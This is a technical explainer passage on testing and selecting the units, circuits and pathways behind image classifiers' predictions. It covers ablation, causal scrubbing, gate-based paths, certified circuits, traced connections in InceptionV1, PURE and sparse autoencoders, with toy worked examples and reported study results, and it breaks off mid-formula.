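Trained networks have such redundancy too. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found two units in the first hidden layer of a digit classifier that seemed to do the same job for one class. The network misclassified a large part of that class only when both units were ablated. Testing every pair is feasible in a small layer, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and far too many larger sets to try. So if ablating one unit has no effect, that is only weak evidence against its route.

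A sufficiency test can also mislead if the network still predicts the label when everything is ablated. For example, if mean ablation uses averages over 50 pictures with only a horse's shape and 50 with only a tag, both units get the value 0.5, and the score is 1. The classifier then outputs "horse" without using anything from the picture, so every set of units counts as sufficient, including the empty set. Averaging over pictures from many classes makes this less likely, and ablating the whole layer shows whether it has happened.

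### The units behind "ski resort"

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested both necessity and sufficiency in a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They studied the 512 units of its last convolutional layer.

Researchers zeroed one unit at a time, without retraining the network, and measured how accurately the network could still tell a given class from all the others. They gave images of the class and images of other classes equal total weight, so guessing would score 50%. They used training images to rank the units by importance to each class, then removed sets of units and measured accuracy on images not used for the ranking. For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

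| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without 20 of its 512 units, the network could hardly recognize ski resorts, but it still named scenes in general almost as well as before, which rules out general damage as the explanation. With only those 20 units left, it could recognize ski resorts nearly as well as the intact network, but could name almost nothing else. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing each class's top 20 units lowered accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

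There is strong evidence that these units matter for the class, but weaker evidence that the names "snow" and "trees" describe them accurately. Bau and colleagues named each unit by comparing the regions where it was most active with regions that another vision network had marked as snow, trees and so on. Zeroing a unit also removes its response to anything other than what it is named after.

The experiment also doesn't show how many routes lead to "ski resort". Perhaps the network recognizes some resorts by their slopes and others by chalets among trees. The top 20 units would then include units for both, and the accuracies in the table could be the same as with a single route. To separate the routes, someone would have to zero the snow unit alone and see which pictures the network stops labeling "ski resort", then do the same with the house and tree units.

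### Controls

Removing random sets of units of the same size from the same layer shows how much harm any removal of that size would do. Some of 512 units will look important on a small collection of images by luck, so it is important to test on held-out images, as Bau and colleagues did. Other classes need checking one by one as well as on average, because *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit tends to have little effect on overall accuracy but can cause a large loss for a few classes.

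These controls are not enough by themselves. In Yavuz's capital-city experiment, zeroing the chosen neurons did far more damage than zeroing random ones, and it lowered the preference for the right answer by 24% on ten new questions. Replacing the neurons' activations with values from other inputs exposed the problem. The equivalent test in the horse classifier would be to replace the tag unit's activation with its values from other horse pictures, with and without a tag.

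The choice of ablation also affects faithfulness, meaning how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) recounts earlier evidence that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to apparently minor details of the ablation, and so partly reflect the researcher's choices. If a circuit passes only with zero ablation, the result may come from setting activations to zero rather than from the circuit itself.

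### Causal scrubbing

Ablating a unit tests one claim at a time, but an explanation usually includes several claims about which units matter, what each one represents and how later units combine them. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tests these claims together. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple computations and matches each one to a part of the network. The diagram implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If a unit represents only whether a tag is present, its activation can be swapped between any two pictures that both have the tag or both lack it. A unit left out of the diagram can take its activation from any picture.

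The algorithm works backwards from the output towards the input, making all these swaps at random. It chooses new pictures for each branch, so one run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

The toy classifier's inputs are four equally common pictures, with shape only, tag only, both or neither. To test the hypothesis that only the shape matters, the tag unit gets its activation from a random picture, and the shape unit gets its activation from a picture with the same value for shape. The two pictures with a shape stay "horse", with a score of 1 or 3. The other two are labeled "horse" half the time, depending on the tag in the random picture. Overall, the label matches the original 75% of the time. Comparing each picture's label with that of a random picture would already give a 62.5% match, so the hypothesis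 covers only a third of the distance from 62.5% to 100%. A hypothesis that includes both shape and tag reaches 100%.

Redwood Research used a similar scale, based on the network's error instead of its labels. They tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. One partial version of the explanation recovered 88% of the performance and another recovered 84%, but the two combined recovered 72%. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. A simple explanation of how a small language model continues repeated text recovered 35% of the performance, which rose to 86% after the researchers added several more paths for information.

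A false explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. The test cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, such as a horse's legs and its saddle if every horse wears one. It can also miss a part of the network that suppresses a route, because removing that part may improve performance and hide other gaps in the explanation. The result is an average, so swaps that help some pictures can cancel out swaps that harm others, which is a good reason to look at individual pictures.

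The method has had little follow-up. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, later said one reason was that it makes researchers' explanations look bad, in his view because they are unimpressive. He came to doubt that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of large networks. A member of the research team also commented, a few months after the work, that the percentages are hard to interpret.

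### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counted the alternative explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. These networks had learned logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

One way to explain such a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The study tested every candidate circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps but always give the same output.

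The opposite approach is to start with an algorithm and look for the place where the network carries it out. This uses activation patching. Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate step $z$, and the researcher thinks that the activations $h_S$ represent it. They take two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and insert the activations for $x'$ into the run on $x$. If they are right, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same change:

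$$f\big(x;\ h_S \leftarrow h_S(x')\big) = A\big(x;\ z \leftarrow z(x')\big)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which replacing some of a network's activations on one input with those from the other gives the output that a proposed algorithm predicts. In one study, several different algorithms reached a perfect score of 1, and one algorithm could fit several parts of the network equally well. The search found 159 perfect mappings. In a network trained on images of digits, the study counted 3,209 valid circuits.

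Yavuz's second experiment suggests that the finding is not limited to tiny networks, at least for language models. It used questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz took the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question about the country and patched them into the run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer (in this example, "France") above the final one ("Paris"). Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and found that in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce this effect alone. This happened mostly when the model's confidence in its answer had been low before patching, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

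Stricter criteria can reduce the number of explanations. For the tagged horse in the toy classifier, six of the eight possible sets of units preserve the label. These are the sets that contain the shape unit, the tag unit or both. Only two of them also preserve the exact score, and the smaller of those two leaves out the grass unit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also discusses requiring an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. A better theory may help to state such criteria, and Geiger (2025) unifies activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis under a theory called causal abstraction. But many mappings passed the interchange test perfectly, so even a precise criterion need not give a unique answer.

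Alternatively, the different circuits may be one mechanism found in slightly different places. The evidence is mixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites a study in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, but reports that its own circuits were not interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that some networks run several procedures in parallel. In one language model with 7 billion parameters, several circuits wrote the answer at the same time.

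For some purposes, an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the network. For example, a hospital that wants to stop a classifier from relying on chest drains can test whether the proposed change works on X-rays without drains. This standard isn't enough for counting the routes to a label, because two circuits that both meet it could be two routes or two descriptions of the same one.

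## Selecting the units a prediction depends on

Ablation and patching test a set of units that someone has already chosen. Testing every possible set is infeasible, because even one layer of 512 units has about $10^{154}$ possible sets. Researchers have therefore developed ways to select a small set automatically, either for one picture or for a whole class.

### A multiplier for every channel

In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues turned the selection into a training problem in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. They leave the network's weights unchanged and multiply each channel's output by a number of its own, the control gate $\lambda_j$. For each picture, they search for gates that preserve the network's output while most of the gates shrink to zero:

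$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\sum_i p_i \log q_i(\lambda) + \gamma \sum_j \lambda_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact network gives to class $i$, and $q_i(\lambda)$ is the probability with the gates in place. The first term is smallest when the two agree. The second penalizes every open gate, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.05. Since the gates are fitted to the network's own output, the method needs no correct label and also works on images that the network misclassifies.

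All gates start at 1, and 30 steps of gradient descent adjust them. Gates can rise above 1, up to 10, to compensate for channels that have closed. The method keeps the gates with the lowest loss from the steps at which the network still gives its original label. The channels whose gates are above zero form the picture's critical data routing path.

On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the average path contained 13.5% of the channels in VGG-16. Two simpler methods, which removed the smallest weights or activations until the label changed, kept about 89%. The supplementary material reports average paths of 22.4% for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and 12.0% for ResNet-50. The label stays the same by construction, and the other probabilities barely worsened. With only the path kept, the correct class was among VGG-16's top five for 88.5% of the photographs, compared with 90.0% for the intact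 network.

To test whether the channels with the largest gates were necessary, Wang and colleagues zeroed them and left the rest of the network intact. Zeroing only 1% of each path, or about five channels per picture, lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points, although some of that drop may come from the unnatural activations that zeroing produces. Zeroing whole paths lowered accuracy to nearly zero.

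The gates for one picture form a list of about 4,000 numbers covering the whole network, and researchers can cluster these lists as they would activations. The three main clusters of tench pictures were side views of the fish, squatting anglers holding it, and awkward pictures, including a rotated one. Pictures of acoustic guitars split into singers on stage and front views of the instrument.

The angler cluster could well be a separate route to "tench". But a fish held up by an angler also has a different position and size, so the network may need different channels to recognize the same fish. Erasing the anglers would help decide between these explanations, but the study only looked at the clusters. Online workers also compared clusters for 100 classes, and found the gate clusters more consistent in 52% of comparisons and clusters of ordinary activations more consistent in 22%. This comparison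 measures only how alike the pictures look.

Another use of the gates was to detect adversarial pictures, which are altered imperceptibly to make the network output a chosen wrong label. The gates for such a picture resembled those for the original in early layers, but those for pictures of the wrong class in later layers. A classifier trained on the gates separated altered from unaltered pictures with an AUC of 0.905, using only one original picture per class for training.

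### Reproducing the output with units that were off

The objective rewards any set of channels that gives the right output, including sets that the network did not use. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) showed that such sets can contain units that were inactive for the image. As with ablation, removing an active unit can activate a later unit that was inactive.

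For example, suppose that a horse classifier has two early units, for a horse's outline and for grass, and two later ones:

$$\text{shape} = \max(0, \text{outline}), \qquad \text{indoor} = \max(0, \text{outline} - \text{grass})$$

The score is 2 · shape + 2 · indoor − 1. For a horse on grass, both early units have activation 1:

| Units kept | Shape | Indoor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 0 | 1 |
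| Outline and shape | 1 | removed | 1 |
| Outline and indoor | removed | 1 | 1 |

Both smaller sets contain two units and reproduce the score exactly. But the indoor unit was off in the intact network and came on only because the grass unit was removed. A person reading the last set as an explanation would conclude that the network had detected a horse indoors.

To test how severe this problem can be, Khakzar and colleagues designed an algorithm that deliberately provokes it. The algorithm repeatedly removes the active unit that matters least to the output, but never a unit that is off. When it had reduced VGG-16 to 10% of its units, about 69% of the remaining units had originally been off, on average over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With the gate method, the share was only about 8% if the gates started at 1, as in the original study. If the gates started at random values, the selected paths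 departed much further from the originally active units.

In the toy classifier with shape and tag units, the gates' starting values affect how important each unit appears. For a tagged horse, the score with gates is $2\lambda_{\text{shape}} + 2\lambda_{\text{tag}} - 1$. The score and the penalty depend only on the sum of the gates, so training changes both gates equally and preserves the difference between them. Gates that start at (1, 1) settle at about (0.9, 0.9). Gates that start at (0.9, 0.1) settle at about (1.3, 0.5), which makes the shape look more than twice as important as the tag, although both contribute equally.

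The criticism therefore applies more to the objective than to the 2018 results. Khakzar and colleagues found that paths from gates starting at 1 still overlapped considerably with their own, and suggest that this is why the original study found meaningful paths. But if finding meaningful paths depends partly on the starting values, a path can't be trusted just because it reproduces the output well.

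Their rule that an inactive unit contributes nothing is also weak, because they prove it by comparing each unit with an activation of zero, and a unit already at zero can't differ from that. In the earlier example with a horse's head and legs, the unit $u$ is on when neither is visible and suppresses the shape unit. When a horse is visible, the shape unit is active because $u$ is off. Patching in the value of $u$ from an image of an empty lawn would remove the label "horse", but a method that skips inactive units would never select $u$.

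### Choosing units by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose to rank units by how much they contribute in the intact network. The simpler of their two measures is the size of activation times gradient, which gave a contribution of zero to both the head and the legs of a fully visible horse. The other, integrated gradients, follows the score as the activations $a$ of a layer rise from zero to their actual values:

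$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps. In the same example, the head and legs fully activate the shape unit once they reach half their full values. The head and legs each get a contribution of 1, which together add up to the score's rise from −1 to 1. In general, the contributions in a layer add up to the change in the score from zeroing that layer. This puts layers on a common scale, so the method can rank all units in the network together and keep, say, the top 10%.

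The paper also proves that pathways chosen this way are locally linear. It first replaces every unit outside the pathway with a constant, equal to that unit's activation for the picture. A unit in the pathway has a contribution above zero, so it must be on, and its sum $z_j$ before the cutoff at zero must be positive. To switch it off, the pixels have to change by a distance of at least

$$\frac{|z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_j \rVert}$$

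For a sum of 0.3 and a gradient of length 6, this distance is 0.05. There are finitely many units, so the smallest distance is also above zero. Within that smallest distance, no unit in the pathway switches off, and the simplified network only multiplies and adds.

However, the region may be tiny, and the intact network is also linear in a small region around almost every picture. The proof also freezes the other units at their normal activations, which preserves their influence, so it doesn't show that the pathway is sufficient for the label. In practice, the proof justifies using the gradient of the simplified network as a map of which pixels matter to the pathway.

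In one of several tests of the selection, Khakzar and colleagues generated pictures that maximized the class score using only 2% of VGG-16's units. For a photograph of figs, pathways chosen by contribution produced recognizable figs. Pathways chosen by pruning, which removes units while preserving the output, produced something like noise, except those from the gate method starting at 1.

The other tests evaluated the pixel maps. The maps changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, as they should. The researchers then removed pixels, starting with the least important, and measured how much the output changed. On ImageNet, the summary score was 0.010 for their maps and 0.041 for integrated gradients applied directly to pixels, where lower is better. They also removed the most important pixels and retrained the network. Lower accuracy is better in this test because it means the remaining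 pixels carry less information about the class. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy summarized over all levels of removal was 0.099 with their maps and 0.242 with integrated gradients.

These are clear improvements, but they are stronger evidence about the maps than about the pathways. Grad-CAM, an older method that weights the channels of one layer and selects no pathway, scored 0.009 and 0.096 on the same two tests.

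### One set of units for a whole class

A set of units selected for a single picture may depend on that picture's peculiarities. In *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, Wang, Hu and Su (2019) instead learned one set of gates for each ImageNet class. Half the training pictures belonged to the class and half to others, and the gates had to preserve the network's prediction of whether each picture belonged to the class. Related classes, such as beer bottles, cocktail shakers and coffee mugs, ended up with similar gates.

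When a class has two routes, a single set of gates must either include the units for both or leave one route out. Suppose every horse picture shows either a shape or a tag. With the tag gate closed, a tag picture scores −1 instead of 1. As the gate starts to open, that picture's loss falls at a rate of 0.92, while the penalty rises at a rate of 0.05. Since half the training pictures come from other classes, opening the gate reduces the total of loss and penalty only if tag pictures make up more than about 11% of the horse class. If they make up less, the set leaves out the tag unit. Otherwise it includes both units but doesn't show that some pictures use one and some the other.

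Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, select units for a class without training any gates. They multiply each channel's average activation over the class by a measure of how strongly the class score responds to that channel, and keep the channels with the largest products. On a VGG16 network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they kept 10% of the channels (52 of 512) in each of the last six convolutional layers, for one class at a time. They kept every channel in the earlier layers, because those layers detect simple patterns that all classes depend on.

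Without retraining, the reduced networks accepted an average of 98.6% of the pictures of their own class, with a low of 95% for cats. They also accepted 11.0% of pictures from other classes. If all ten classes are equally common, 1,000 pictures include 100 of the chosen class and 900 others, and the network accepts about 99 from each group, so about half of the pictures it accepts belong to other classes. The selected channels carry most of the evidence for the class, but the reduced networks have lost much of their ability to reject other classes.

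This ranking can also drop the rarer of two routes, for the same reason that ranking units by their average contribution missed the hummingbird's feeder.

### One unit per layer in a vision transformer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, choose a much smaller set for each picture: one MLP unit per layer, or 12 of the 36,864 such units in ViT-Base. They build this neuron path greedily. They take the first-layer unit with the highest score, then the second-layer unit that gives the highest joint score with it, and so on. The joint score is

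$$\text{JAS} = \sum_n w_n \int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial F(\alpha w)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha$$

where $w$ contains the activations of the chosen units and $F$ is the probability of the picture's label. This resembles integrated gradients, but it multiplies every unit's activation by every unit's gradient. Suppose one unit has activation 1 and a constant gradient of 0.2, and another has activation 3 and no effect on the output. Integrated gradients would give the pair 0.2, while the joint score is (1 + 3) · 0.2 = 0.8. A strongly active unit can thus raise the score without affecting the label. For the largest of the four models tested, the average score was 1.009, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

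The chosen units affect the output. Zeroing them lowered the accuracy of ViT-Base by 2.4 percentage points, whereas zeroing the most active unit in each layer made almost no difference. In MAE-B-16, a transformer of the same size that had first learned to fill in missing patches, the drop was 26.5 points. Doubling the chosen activations raised accuracy by 2.0 points in ViT-Base and 7.3 points in MAE-B-16. These gains are less impressive than they sound, because the method had picked units that favour the given label. The small drop in ViT-Base also shows that most pictures keep their label without the chosen units.

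Since every picture has its own path, the method could separate routes within a class. The study counted how often each unit appeared in the paths of a class's 50 pictures and found that in most layers a few units recurred. It then joined the most common unit in each layer into one path. This combined path may not match any picture's path, a problem that counting whole paths would avoid. For example, if 40% of pictures follow the path A→P, 30% follow B→R and 30% follow C→R, then A and R are the most common units, but no picture follows A→R.

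The researchers also kept the most common units for each class and zeroed the other MLP units. They chose the units from 40 pictures per class and tested them on the other 10. With five units kept in each of the 12 layers, accuracy was 54.1%. Choosing units by their activation alone gave 53.2%, so the joint score added little here. Both tests used the correct class to decide which units to keep, which may itself have pushed the network towards the right label.

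### Circuits that survive changes to the example pictures

The units selected for a class depend on the pictures used to represent it. Replacing a few crocodile photographs with others can change the selected circuit, so the circuit may reflect the sample rather than the class. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) addresses this by keeping only the units that are selected consistently. The method can be used with any selection algorithm, including those that select connections.

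For each of 100 ImageNet classes, the method starts with 50 pictures and deletes each picture with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20. An ordinary selection algorithm then keeps a fixed share of each layer's channels, choosing those with the highest average relevance on the remaining pictures. The method repeats this 1,000 times with different deletions. A channel selected in more than 95% of runs goes into the certified circuit, and one rejected in more than 95% is certified as outside it. The method abstains on all other channels, which also stay out of the circuit.

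This technique is called randomized smoothing, and the guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 pictures. With probability 0.6, a run deletes that picture anyway, and then the replacement makes no difference. The share of runs that select a channel can therefore change by at most 0.4. A channel selected in more than 95% of runs is still selected in more than 55%, which is a majority. With a deletion probability $p$ and a threshold $\tau$, the majority is safe against $r$ changes, where

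$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this gives $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single picture. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the true shares are only estimated from 1,000 runs. Larger values of $r$ require deleting more pictures per run. With 1,000 pictures per class, Anani and colleagues reached $r = 59$ and still got better circuits than the ordinary algorithm did.

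The theorem in the paper is stronger than its proof supports. The proof shows only that the majority decision across runs stays the same after the change, but the theorem states that a certified decision does, and the paper describes the whole circuit as provably unchanged. A channel selected in 96% of runs could fall to 56%, and the method would then abstain on it. A channel at 94% could rise above the threshold and join the circuit. The guarantee also covers only what the algorithm selects, so a channel that detects a photographer's tag would easily be certified if most of the pictures had tags.

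To measure accuracy, Anani and colleagues zeroed all channels outside a class's circuit and counted how many pictures of that class still got the right label. The table shows the best result over all circuit sizes for ResNet-101, with the share of channels kept in brackets:

| Test pictures | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the pictures used for selection | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
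| Blurred ImageNet pictures | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| Natural pictures that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate in every row. Averaging over many runs explains only part of this, since circuits made of all channels selected in more than half of the runs did worse than the certified ones. For "digital watch", the method abstained on channels that responded to hands and wrists and kept those that responded to watch faces. But the advantage depends on the setting. When the selection used average activation instead of relevance, certified circuits reached 82% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80% for ordinary circuits. On ViT-Base, the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two points.

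A circuit can have high accuracy here without being faithful to the network. In the last row, the circuits label 94% of the pictures correctly, while the full network labels only 7% correctly. Zeroing the other channels probably removes much of the evidence for competing classes. Because the test for each class contains only pictures of that class, a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. The measure doesn't count wrongly accepted pictures, such as the 11% that Yu and colleagues found.

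Certification also makes the circuit more likely to lose a second route. Suppose 30 of 50 horse pictures show only a shape and 20 show only a tag. If the algorithm keeps one unit, it selects the shape unit in roughly 85% of runs, so the method abstains on both units and the circuit is empty. If it keeps two units, both routes stay in the circuit at these proportions. A rare route is still lost, because the algorithm has no basis for selecting the tag unit in a run without tag pictures. With five tag pictures among the 50, all five are missing from $0.6^5$, or about 8%, of runs. The tag unit then can't reach the 95% threshold, and the circuit loses the tag route while still labelling 90% of the pictures correctly.

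## Tracing the connections that carry a prediction

Researchers trace the connections between units because a list of important units does not show how they affect each other. Suppose the list includes one unit for a horse's shape and another for its saddle. The saddle unit might activate the shape unit, or it might raise the class score without going through the shape unit. In a convolutional network, the connections are the weights between channels. In a vision transformer, they usually run through the residual stream, where one component adds its output and a later one takes it as input.

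### Dog heads facing left and right

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced connections by hand in InceptionV1, the network used for the activation atlas. A connection between two channels of a convolutional network is a small grid of weights. Activity in the earlier channel raises the later channel's activation if the weight at that position is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. For example, the 5 by 5 grid connecting a crude curve detector to a later curve detector has positive weights along a curve, so the later detector responds when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

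One of their examples is a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one with units for heads facing left and the other with units for heads facing right. At each step, negative weights between the pathways let activity in one suppress the other. Some of these units respond to a head together with a neck, and their weights are positive only where the head is on the correct side of the neck. The pathways then merge into units that respond to a head facing either way. The positive weights from the two pathways spread out from the centre of the grid in different directions, which brings the snouts to the same point.

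A toy version shows what the negative weights do. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a head facing left and right:

$$L = \max(0,\ l - r), \qquad R = \max(0,\ r - l), \qquad \text{head} = L + R$$

| Evidence (left, right) | L | R | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ambiguous evidence becomes a clear decision for one side, and equal evidence for both cancels out. Olah and colleagues therefore say the real circuit has some of the properties of XOR. They were surprised to find it because the network could have detected heads by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

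If the circuit works as described, two photographs of the same breed can activate the same head detector through different connections and then follow the same pathway. Clustering activations in the last hidden layer could not separate the two photographs, because their pathways have merged by then.

To find out what individual units detect, Olah and colleagues generated images that maximize each unit's activation and looked at the photographs that activate it most. They tested the curve detectors much more thoroughly. They drew artificial curves at many angles, rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next started, and wrote a set of weights by hand that largely reproduced the originals. For the dog-head circuit, they relied mainly on reading the weights and only planned to test it by editing them. They also mention more direct connections from parts of the head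 to the final detectors, which bypass both pathways, so the weights alone do not show how much of a dog's class score comes through the mirrored pathways. Zeroing the left-facing units would help show this. If much of the score comes through the mirrored pathways, the network should then have trouble with dogs facing left but not with dogs facing right.

### Cars spread over dog detectors

Another circuit in InceptionV1 shows why tracing is often harder than this. A unit in one of the later middle layers detects cars, with positive weights for windows at the top of its grid and for wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, which has no similar car detector, the car unit feeds several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, making them polysemantic. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets the network represent more features than it has units.

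The network can still recover the car if cars and dogs rarely appear together. Suppose that one unit computes poodle + car and another computes beagle + car. A later unit with activation

$$\max(0,\ \text{unit}_1 + \text{unit}_2 - 1)$$

is 1 for a car and 0 for a single dog of either breed. It makes a mistake only when a poodle and a beagle appear together. But someone who traces the car score backwards finds two units whose strongest pictures may well be dogs, and could conclude that the network recognizes cars by their resemblance to dogs. The problem grows when both ends of a connection are mixed. If each of two connected units has five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

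### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Mixed units are easier to handle if their meanings come from different inputs. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, split a unit on this basis. They take the 100 pictures that activate unit $k$ most strongly and compute how much each unit $i$ in the layer below contributes to its activation:

$$R_i = a_i\, \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

Each contribution to a hidden unit is an activation multiplied by the gradient of that unit. Others use the same product with the gradient of a class score. K-means then groups the pictures by their lists of contributions, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit. For a new picture, the active virtual unit is the one whose group centre is nearest.

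In the toy horse classifier, suppose the shape unit computes max(0, legs + saddle). A wild horse gives it the contributions (1, 0) and a saddle on a fence gives it (0, 1). The unit has activation 1 both times, but the two pictures end up in different groups.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the last hidden layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. One unit in ResNet-50 responded to both printed letters and orcas, and another to both badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. Most units were not like this. Splitting the pictures into two groups made those within each group much more alike for only a few hundred of the 2,048 units.

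They also compared their groups with groups based on the activations of the whole layer. They used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to measure how alike the pictures in each group were. Grouping by contributions gave clearer groups in all three networks, whether they split the pictures into two, three, four or five groups. A unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon shows why. Its pictures also contain aeroplanes and boats, which change many other activations in the layer but contribute little to this unit. Grouping by contributions leaves them out for the same reason that it left out the grass in the toy classifier.

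Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is an imperfect measure. One unit seemed to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the windmills from the dogs, although the unit probably responds to the same shape in both. K-means would split even a unit that has only one meaning. Because nobody ablated a virtual unit, the groups remain hypotheses about what the network does.

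PURE should also split a unit with one meaning if several pathways activate it, such as the detector for dog heads facing either way. Finding routes requires that split, though it goes beyond PURE's original purpose and isn't needed for naming units.

### Following one feature forward

PURE traces connections back by only one layer. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), Kwon, Lee and Choi follow features forward through many layers, starting from the picture instead of the class. They select every unit whose activation for the picture is among the top 1% of its activations across the dataset. They build a separate circuit from each of these root units by testing its connections to the next layer, then the connections of the units they find there, and so on until no connection passes the test.

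A connection has to pass two tests. For the first, they zero the source unit and measure how far the target's activation falls, counting any rise as zero. The threshold comes from a statistical method for extreme values. The other test compares the pictures that activate the two units most:

$$S_{SF} = \frac{|S_{\text{source}} \cap S_{\text{target}}|}{|S_{\text{source}}|}$$

If 10 of the source's 50 strongest pictures are also among the target's strongest, the overlap is 0.2. The connection counts only if this overlap is above average.

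A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including one for the sky behind it, one for flags and one for a clock. To check that such circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues zeroed all their units for 100 ImageNet pictures and compared the result with zeroing equally many other units:

| Average class score | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 |
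| Circuit units zeroed | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 |
| Random units zeroed | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 |
| Units outside the circuits zeroed | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 |

The effect is large, but the comparison favors the method because the circuits start from the most strongly activated units. A random sample includes many units that are nearly or entirely off, and zeroing them has little effect. Random units with similar activations would be a harder test. In a study with 33 participants, more than 90% found the connections appropriate, but people can only judge whether a connection looks sensible.

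The two tests would also miss much of the dog-head circuit. They would miss the mutual suppression between left and right because the method ignores connections that lower an activation. They may also miss the merging step. If half of the final unit's strongest pictures face left and half face right, at most half of each side's strongest pictures can be among them. More generally, requiring overlap favours connections that pass along the same feature over those that combine different features into a new one, such as wheels and windows into a car.

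The method is more convincing for investigating a particular mistake. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as "soccer ball". Zeroing a circuit whose pictures resembled soccer balls raised the schipperke score, as did doubling the activations in a circuit for that kind of dog.

### Replacing units with features

Instead of splitting mixed units one at a time, a researcher can translate a whole layer into new features. A sparse autoencoder does this. It is a small network trained to rewrite a list of activations $x$ as a few active features from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original list:

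$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Each active feature adds its own fixed direction to the rebuilt list, $\hat{x}$. The error term, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder does not rebuild.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses such dictionaries to trace routes through vision transformers. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and annotated 6,600 features by hand across three networks. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts rated features easier to interpret than individual neurons in every layer.

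To find a circuit for one picture, they estimate how much a feature $u$ affects the class score $m$ through a feature $d$ in the next layer:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\, \frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\, (u - u')$$

Here $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. The method selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the preceding layer that most affect those already selected, and continues back to the first layer. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit had features for green in layers 0 to 5, for round shapes from layer 6, and for round fruit by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9.

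They measured faithfulness as the share of the class score that a circuit $C$ restores, relative to the full model $G$ and an empty circuit:

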